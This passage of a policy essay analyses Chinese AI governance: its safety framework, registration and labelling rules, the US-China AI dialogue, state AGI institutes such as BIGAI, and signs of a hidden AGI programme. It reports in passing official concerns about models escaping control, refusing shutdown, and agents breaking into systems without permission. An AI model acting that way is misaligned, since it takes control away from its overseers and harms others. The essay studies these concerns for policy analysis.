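The committee's list is also very broad. Besides loss of control, the OhmyNews columnist finds illegal content that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and the strain that AI puts on China's carbon targets. One clause lists supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides. The columnist writes that Americans fear technology escaping from people, while Chinese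 officials fear it escaping from the order of state and society. This contrast is a little too simple, since by the columnist's own account the Chinese list includes the American dangers as well. But the list is so long that it is hard to tell which items the drafters think likely, and adding another has no downside for them.

### What companies must do before a launch

The binding rules are much narrower:

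| Rules | What companies must do | What AI has to be capable of for the rule to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services, 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public | Writing something the state forbids |
| Labelling, 2025 | Mark text, pictures, sound and video made by AI | Producing fakes that people believe |
| Human-like services, 2026 | Protect users of companion chatbots from harms such as dependence | Keeping a person emotionally attached |

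AI could do all of these things before the rules existed. The third set, in force since July 2026, covers programs that imitate a person's character and manner. It sounds closest to AGI, but a companion chatbot can seem very human and still be useless at most of the work people do, and an AGI that designed chips but never made conversation might not count as human-like.

The priorities behind these rules predate chatbots. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a pair of commentaries on Chinese texts from after ChatGPT's release, Rebecca Arcesati explains that regulators were turning broad obligations into technical standards, partly to keep chatbots from producing politically undesirable information. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University writes that the first priority is managing risk, particularly where content might threaten the regime. He traces the leadership's concern with influence over public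 opinion to at least 1989.

That priority can hold back Chinese companies. In 2023, when they badly wanted an answer to ChatGPT, Baidu waited months for permission to release its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. ChinaTalk's sceptic says that licensing takes several months for some companies and describes China as "speed-walking with a leash". That description fits China's treatment of products better than its treatment of research, because the licence governs what a company may offer the public, and Baidu could go on training better models while it waited. A state in a hurry to reach AGI might tolerate late chatbots as long as its laboratories kept working, although companies would lose some income and user feedback.

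Registration has since become routine. According to headlines beside a September 2026 news item on the business site Yicai, Shanghai had just added two registered generative AI services, after Beijing added two in July and Shanghai added three in June.

The draft export controls of October 2026 come closer to regulating capability, since they would cover some large models for ranking among the world's best. But export controls keep technology from foreigners, so they would not stop a company from offering a dangerous model to customers in China.

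### Governance as foreign policy

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for all countries. One principle is that developers should ensure AI always remains under human control. The phrase Xi used in Shanghai and Washington in 2026 came from this diplomatic text, which was then almost three years old. In it, China also objected to countries using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt the supply of AI technology. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before the announcement.

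According to Xinhua, the committee wrote the first two versions of its safety framework to carry out this initiative. This links even the framework's list of technical risks to foreign policy, though a Chinese committee has good reason to cite Xi's initiative whatever its members' own priorities are.

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan covers safety as well as computing infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries. The organization was founded a year later with 29 signatories. Two Chinese academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, had recommended something similar soon after ChatGPT appeared. According to Arcesati, they proposed that China create regional organizations to cooperate on large models, share training data and technology, and help other countries build infrastructure,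 in order to counter an American-led technology alliance of democracies. They also thought that China would struggle to overtake its rivals in AI, and that generative AI would lead to a monopolistic world of haves and have-nots.

That history suggests the organization is mainly a way to win influence, which a government can want whether AI turns out to be like electricity or a new species. China's willingness to share is slight evidence against the view that Beijing sees AI as a decisive weapon, but it has not promised to share its best models with the other signatories.

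Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China would stay out of "unrestrained international competition" belongs to the same diplomacy, but it commits China to very little. It leaves room for restrained competition, and Ding did not say what the restraint would be. Beijing's refusal of most H200 chips in 2026 is consistent with the promise, but officials had industrial reasons for it. Ding also spoke before AI agents had broken into other people's systems on a large scale, so we can infer little from his promise about how China would act if its own developers lost control of an agent.

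By September 2026 the foreign ministry was speaking directly about loss of control. A reporter asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about warnings from the American AI industry, including one from a researcher who had just left Anthropic that AI could kill humanity. Guo replied that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He neither endorsed the prediction nor dismissed it. He added that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should play the main role, as China had been saying for years.

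### One dialogue with two names

China and the United States planned to begin formal talks on AI after their leaders met in May 2026. Disagreements over scope and timing delayed them, the Korean journalist 최 writes in *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, citing the *South China Morning Post*. In September, officials instead discussed AI during trade talks in New York. Vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the discussion, CCTV reports. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

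Bessent and He were already in charge of trade, so the governments may have used this channel because it was open. It was still an odd choice if either government thought it might soon lose control of its AI systems, because neither man runs his country's AI policy and they also had tariffs to settle.

Two days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their accounts were much the same apart from the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's announcement, *Urgent* (2026), uses only "artificial intelligence" and "AI", and puts the next round in November. The Chinese foreign ministry called it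 the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" calling the technology superintelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China neither confirmed nor denied this. An unnamed foreign ministry spokesperson said of the wording that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". The spokesperson added that AI was still developing and that all parties could discuss it and seek consensus "in light of the latest situation".

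The spokesperson politely avoided adopting the American term, expressing respect for it but saying "artificial intelligence" throughout. The second sentence of the statement does leave China free to change its vocabulary later. Neither name should be read as a forecast, because the Americans had renamed the whole technology, including systems nobody would call superintelligent. China's refusal to follow them shows caution about an American label more than doubt about superintelligence.

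What the Chinese side wanted to discuss is more informative than what it called the meeting. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, interviewed people involved in the talks, including a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries its account of three likely subjects for November:

- The two sides would discuss how to classify AI risks, and in particular which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control (严重失控).
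- They would settle what each had to report when a model went out of control or escaped (逃逸), how quickly, and what would happen if one side failed to do so.
- They would place AI governance in a wider framework in which China took a full part and more countries had a voice.

The first two subjects go further than Xi has in public, because he has never described how people might lose control of AI. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary isn't an official negotiating text, but a state-linked outlet probably wouldn't discuss escaping models at such length if Beijing regarded the idea as science fiction. The third is the familiar diplomatic request.

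American expectations overlapped with this agenda, and none of the cases discussed required a new kind of AI in 2026. Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said he expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger for the incident channel was an autonomous agent getting into websites in either country without permission. He said both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents and then agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan thought the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

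### Did the November exchange take place?

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible department, according to a *Beijing Daily* item on Wallstreetcn. A week later, sources told the *South China Morning Post* that working-level officials hoped to have the basic framework ready for the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. 최 adds that the officials were also considering a permanent body that would include researchers and companies.

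Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was not the promised exchange. Bessent afterwards described an understanding on military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. Five days after the meeting, a photo caption in Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. The photo accompanied Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in which he called for the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

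The Taiwanese newspaper site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reports that both sides had formally confirmed 27 November for the next round, after meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether officials met that day. Relations were strained the following week, when Guo accused unnamed countries on 4 December of creating a "technological iron curtain" through export controls, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. These tensions needn't have stopped the dialogue, since the two governments had held their first one during a trade dispute.

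### Does fear of losing control imply belief in AGI?

ChinaTalk's believer argues that prominent Chinese thinkers must believe AI could become extraordinarily powerful, because they have said that AGI might threaten human existence. This reasoning is sound for extinction but much weaker for the dangers that officials usually discuss, because an agent can ignore an instruction or break into a database without human-level ability. The argument has also weakened since early 2025, because real incidents have given governments a reason to worry about systems already in use.

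The 2024 drafters evidently thought a self-aware machine was worth including in a list of risks, and the committee later made loss of control more prominent. This is decent evidence that officials responsible for AI safety do not rule out very powerful AI, but it doesn't show whether they expect it in 2030, in 2080 or at all.

The alternative explanation is that talk of control serves China's interests whatever its officials believe. Abroad, it supports the case for shared rules, which would restrain the country in the lead, and makes China look responsible beside an American president who opposes regulation. At home, keeping AI "controllable" also means keeping it from embarrassing the Party. Even the Ministry of State Security writes about AI, and *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) lists its 2026 writing under AI and national security. The ministry's work includes catching spies,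 so it would have reason to write about AI even if models stopped improving. David Cowhig, who translates Chinese documents, considers talk of AI doom a distraction and thinks Chinese leaders are more interested in how AI could help build a country guided by Xi's thought.

This explanation fits the speeches and governance initiatives well, but it doesn't explain why the third framework includes instructions to cancel a retired agent's credentials and clean up the processes it leaves running. Those instructions would do little to impress the United Nations. They suggest that at least some of the regulator's advisers are trying to solve a practical problem with agents that Chinese companies are already installing.

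Whether a rule is binding is better evidence of how urgent regulators considered it than its wording is. At the end of 2026, a Chinese company had to register its chatbot and label the pictures it generated, but the committee's advice on models that refuse to shut down was still optional. If regulators had thought such models would soon be as capable as people, they would have had a strong reason to give binding rules on shutdown priority over registration and labelling. They had already shown with ERNIE Bot that they were willing to delay a product.

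## Is there a state AGI effort outside the language-model companies, or out of public view?

The Chinese state openly funds research whose leaders say they want to build AGI. The best-known centre is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), whose director, Zhu Songchun, wanted AGI to have the status of China's atomic-bomb programme. Its scientists publish results, recruit students and look for customers, so it is much easier for outsiders to study than a secret laboratory would be.

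### The Beijing institute and its neighbours

Zhu set up BIGAI in September 2020, after 28 years in the United States. The institute calls itself a non-profit affiliated with Peking University, Tsinghua University and other academic institutions. Beijing's city government and the national ministries of science and education support it. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University set up a national key laboratory with the science ministry's approval. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, no other Chinese AI laboratory openly had AGI as its sole mission.

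Zhu's researchers chose to work toward a "general agent" rather than build ever larger language models. The agent would have a person's core mental abilities and could perceive, reason, learn, decide, act and cooperate without huge amounts of data. In their theory, it has a value system, V, which represents what it wants, and a world system, U, which represents how physical objects and human society behave. V drives U, so the agent sets its own tasks and uses its knowledge of the world to carry them out, whereas a chatbot usually waits for a request.

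The institute's best-known result is Tongtong, a simulated child. In its 2026 brochure, the institute claims she has reached the intelligence of a child of five or six. But the institute designed the test itself, which has five levels and covers vision, language, cognition, movement, learning and values. The brochure lists BIGAI's *AI gets a mind of its own*, a March 2025 feature in the journal *Science*, as press coverage. The feature carries a note that BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute supported it, so it is closer to advertising than to an independent assessment.

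The institute's work on robots is easier to judge. In March 2026 it unveiled OmniXtreme, a control system that uses a single algorithm to let humanoid robots do backflips and martial-arts kicks, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). This is an advance in controlling a robot's body, but such control is only a small part of what AGI would require.

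BIGAI's brochure gives no total budget or headcount. In 2023 CSET found that BIGAI had recruited about 30 top scientists educated at leading American and British universities. The brochure also presents several related companies. One has raised more than a billion yuan (about $140 million) in total, and another, which is designing a chip for AGI, has raised nearly 100 million yuan. By comparison, DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion in one round.

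BIGAI says it is organised under the "new nationwide system", a term that suggests a crash programme, but its professors explore their own ideas with their students. The institute builds shared platforms, and joint laboratories with companies turn the results into products. Teachers at more than 100 schools use BIGAI's software to prepare lessons, and six aluminium companies use it to detect metal leaks by sound. Even the state institute most committed to AGI evidently has to show that its work is useful in the meantime.

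Chan, writing in February 2026, names two others: the Chongqing Institute for General AI and a general AI research centre that the University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, had just opened. He gives no staff numbers, budget or results for either. Hefei's province, Anhui, had been promoting a "general AI industry" since 2023, so we can infer little about the new centre's ambitions from its name alone.

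The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a separate state-affiliated laboratory, may be just as ambitious about AGI. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, says the path to AGI has been found, according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. In February 2026, BAAI published a paper in *Nature* on whether one model can handle text, images and video by predicting the next piece of data, as language models do with words. Zhu thinks this family of methods is the wrong way to reach AGI, so the state is supporting scientists who disagree about how to get there.

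### CSET's case for several routes

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have argued for years that Americans pay too much attention to large language models and miss China's other approaches. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), which drew on scientific papers, concluded that China was actively researching general AI, that the researchers came from a broad pool of talent, and that most of the work took place around Beijing. Foreign scientists contributed but were not the main drivers.

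The argument also has official support. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science, said China should explore general AI through multiple paths. In 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, the state's main funder of basic research, invited proposals for "humanlike cognitive learning frameworks" and other alternatives to large generative models.

In 2025 Hannas and Chang applied the argument to a single city, Wuhan, in central China. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan’s AI Development*, describe two projects there, run by what they call China's two largest state-funded groups of AGI researchers:

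| | Chinese Academy of Sciences group | Peking University group |
|---|---|---|
| Local institute | Wuhan AI Research, 2021 | PKU-Wuhan Institute for AI, 2022 |
| Main partner | Huawei | BIGAI, whose director is chief scientist |
| Approach | A large model, Zidong Taichu, meant to evolve in "open and complex environments" | Agents that learn inside a simulated society |
| Known size | 200 researchers planned; a claimed 100 billion parameters | A simulated population of millions |
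| Uses | Industry, science and services | City management, including early warning and monitoring of population flows |

The developers hope the two projects will create a loop in which factories, hospitals and city offices use AI, the AI learns from what happens there, and the improved AI goes back into use. Hannas and colleagues call this "embodiment" because the system learns from real surroundings, or a close simulation of them, instead of a fixed body of text. They think the loop is meant to produce AGI, and that Beijing will extend the system to the rest of the country if it works.

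Their evidence comes from institutes' websites, local newspapers, government notices and speeches by the scientists in charge. It shows that the projects exist and that their leaders are aiming at AGI, but not that the loop works, since the authors report no test in which use in Wuhan made an AI system more general. They also treat the science foundation's 2025 guide as confirming state support for the social simulator, but in the passage they quote, the foundation asks for realistic simulations with many agents and does not mention Wuhan.

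The known facilities are small for a national AGI project. The computing centre that hosts Zidong Taichu had 400 petaflops in September 2024. Beijing's public platform reportedly had about 25 times as much six months later, although the two figures may not have been counted in the same way. BIGAI's "small data, big tasks" approach is supposed to need less computing power, and it may, but nobody has built AGI by any method, so we can't say how much any of them needs.

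Hannas and colleagues say DeepSeek's rise confirms that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI. They attribute the goal to Chinese companies, institutes and "the national government". They cite DeepSeek's description of itself and CSET's earlier study of research institutions. These sources establish the aims of a company and some scientists, but not those of the leadership. Pursuing several routes to AGI doesn't show that China is racing, either. The Manhattan Project backed several ways of making bomb material at once, but it funded them on an industrial scale. I'd expect modest funding of several methods from a government that doesn't know which will work and is prepared to wait.

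In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, better explains why these ideas have spread. Qian thinks the movement began among scientists and companies and is gradually gaining influence in Beijing. Many of its members think AGI will need to act in the physical world through robots and learn from the results. Local governments already pay for training sites where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. The approach suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips, which is one reason to be a little suspicious of its popularity among Chinese scientists.

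Qian adds that Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, uses AGI to mean a machine that can sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust as they change. So even if Toner is right that the choice of Zheng shows little interest in language models, Zheng could still have talked about this other kind of AGI. Qian describes the leadership as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

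### An essay on AGI and war

The clearest Chinese military text on AGI is "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考), a full-page article published in the armed forces' newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, on 21 January 2025. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the military's first large computer wargaming system.

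The translation is hardly in doubt here, because Rong and Hu give the Chinese term once and then use the English letters "AGI", and an editor's note describes AGI as a form of human-level intelligence. Rong and Hu expect AGI to do more than improve existing weapons. They think it will speed up science itself and give autonomous weapons such an advantage in attack that striking first becomes the best defence. Better intelligence might prevent some wars that start from miscalculation, they write, but it might also make commanders overconfident.

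They also ask whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, and cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's doubts. They argue that allowing AGI to fire weapons would let a machine decide who lives and dies, but that forbidding it would make AGI a weaker deterrent. They conclude that AI must remain under human control and that China must guard against a surprise attack by an enemy using AGI.

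Rong and Hu give no date for any of this. They are inconsistent about whether AGI already exists, calling large language models "a representative form" of it but also discussing its arrival as a future event. In an afterword, Ye Chaoyang writes that whenever people think they have covered 90% of the road to stronger AI, they look back and find they have barely passed 10%.

An essay like this shows what a senior military academic may say in print. The newspaper's editors check that articles fit Party and military positions, so loss of control and AGI as a strategic weapon were evidently acceptable subjects by early 2025. But the essay isn't doctrine, which commanders set through orders, regulations and training. It appeared in a discussion section, in a column on AI and warfare that had run more than 70 instalments by April 2023. Most of its questions go unanswered, and it names no unit, weapon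 or budget for AGI. Chinese military writing on AI has since turned mostly to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models, buying equipment and connecting command systems.

### Could there be a hidden programme?

In his June 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, found little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort. His central argument, reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks the competitors are mostly American companies racing each other, and that some of them use the threat of China to win investment and lighter regulation. He and Kristy Loke made the same case in The Wire China, writing that they saw "no signs" of major spending on a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

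He also admitted that he had no insight into China's defence sector. This is a serious gap, since a government would be most likely to put a secret AGI project in the military. His finding is strong for the civilian ministries, which have to publish plans to get anything done, but it could go out of date. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is doing so.

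The Chinese government did not clarify the matter when The Washington Times (2025) asked about its AGI efforts. It replied that it had introduced ethical guidelines and regulations for AI.

Chan doubts that the government is hiding such a programme, because officials, state institutes and company founders all use the term AGI openly. Their openness is good evidence that AGI is not a forbidden subject in China. It is weaker evidence against a separate military project, because a government can leave university research open and still classify one laboratory. Chan's three indicators of a race are more useful, since a hidden programme would need chips and computing power whatever officials said in public.

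*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a government should run such a project, suggests further things to watch. Intelligence analysts could estimate data centres' electricity use from grid data, track chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. Here is how these signs and two of Chan's looked in 2026:

| Possible sign of a hidden programme | What happened in 2026 |
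|---|---|
| A very large data centre with no known customers | No publicly known case; MIIT called openly for clusters of 100,000 chips |
| Smuggled or diverted chips with no known user | Traces of banned Nvidia chips, but in models that companies released |
| Leading scientists stop publishing or leave their posts together | No known case; BAAI and BIGAI announced new results |
| The central government takes over computing power | Planners gained more say over where data centres go, but companies kept theirs |
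| The strongest models become secret | Officials drafted licensing rules; open releases continued |

There is an ordinary explanation for the change over data centres, which looks the most suspicious at first. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan says local governments had been building data centres to meet targets, often without checking demand or the local power supply. The planners now want to coordinate construction and get more organisations to use public clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. They would be unlikely to encourage public cloud use if they were about to take that capacity for a secret project.

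The Nvidia H200 chips left in Hong Kong are better evidence against a secret programme, because one with the leaders' backing would have been an obvious user for 600,000 of them. The military might still refuse American chips for fear of hidden vulnerabilities, but it would then have to compete with Chinese companies for domestic ones.

Foreign analysts could also miss work that matters for AGI even when Chinese laboratories do it openly. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that feeds records of agents' work back into model training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Qian considers this an attempt at recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, although the institute did not use that term and tied the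 work to the state's AI Plus targets. Qian does not think the institute was hiding anything, and automating research is useful to a laboratory whatever it believes about AGI.

These signs would be most likely to reveal a programme big enough to compete with the leading American companies. A few hundred military researchers with several thousand chips could work for years without producing any of these signs. They might develop new methods or adapt DeepSeek's published models for the armed forces. But with so little computing power, they would probably need a major scientific breakthrough to reach AGI before the companies did.
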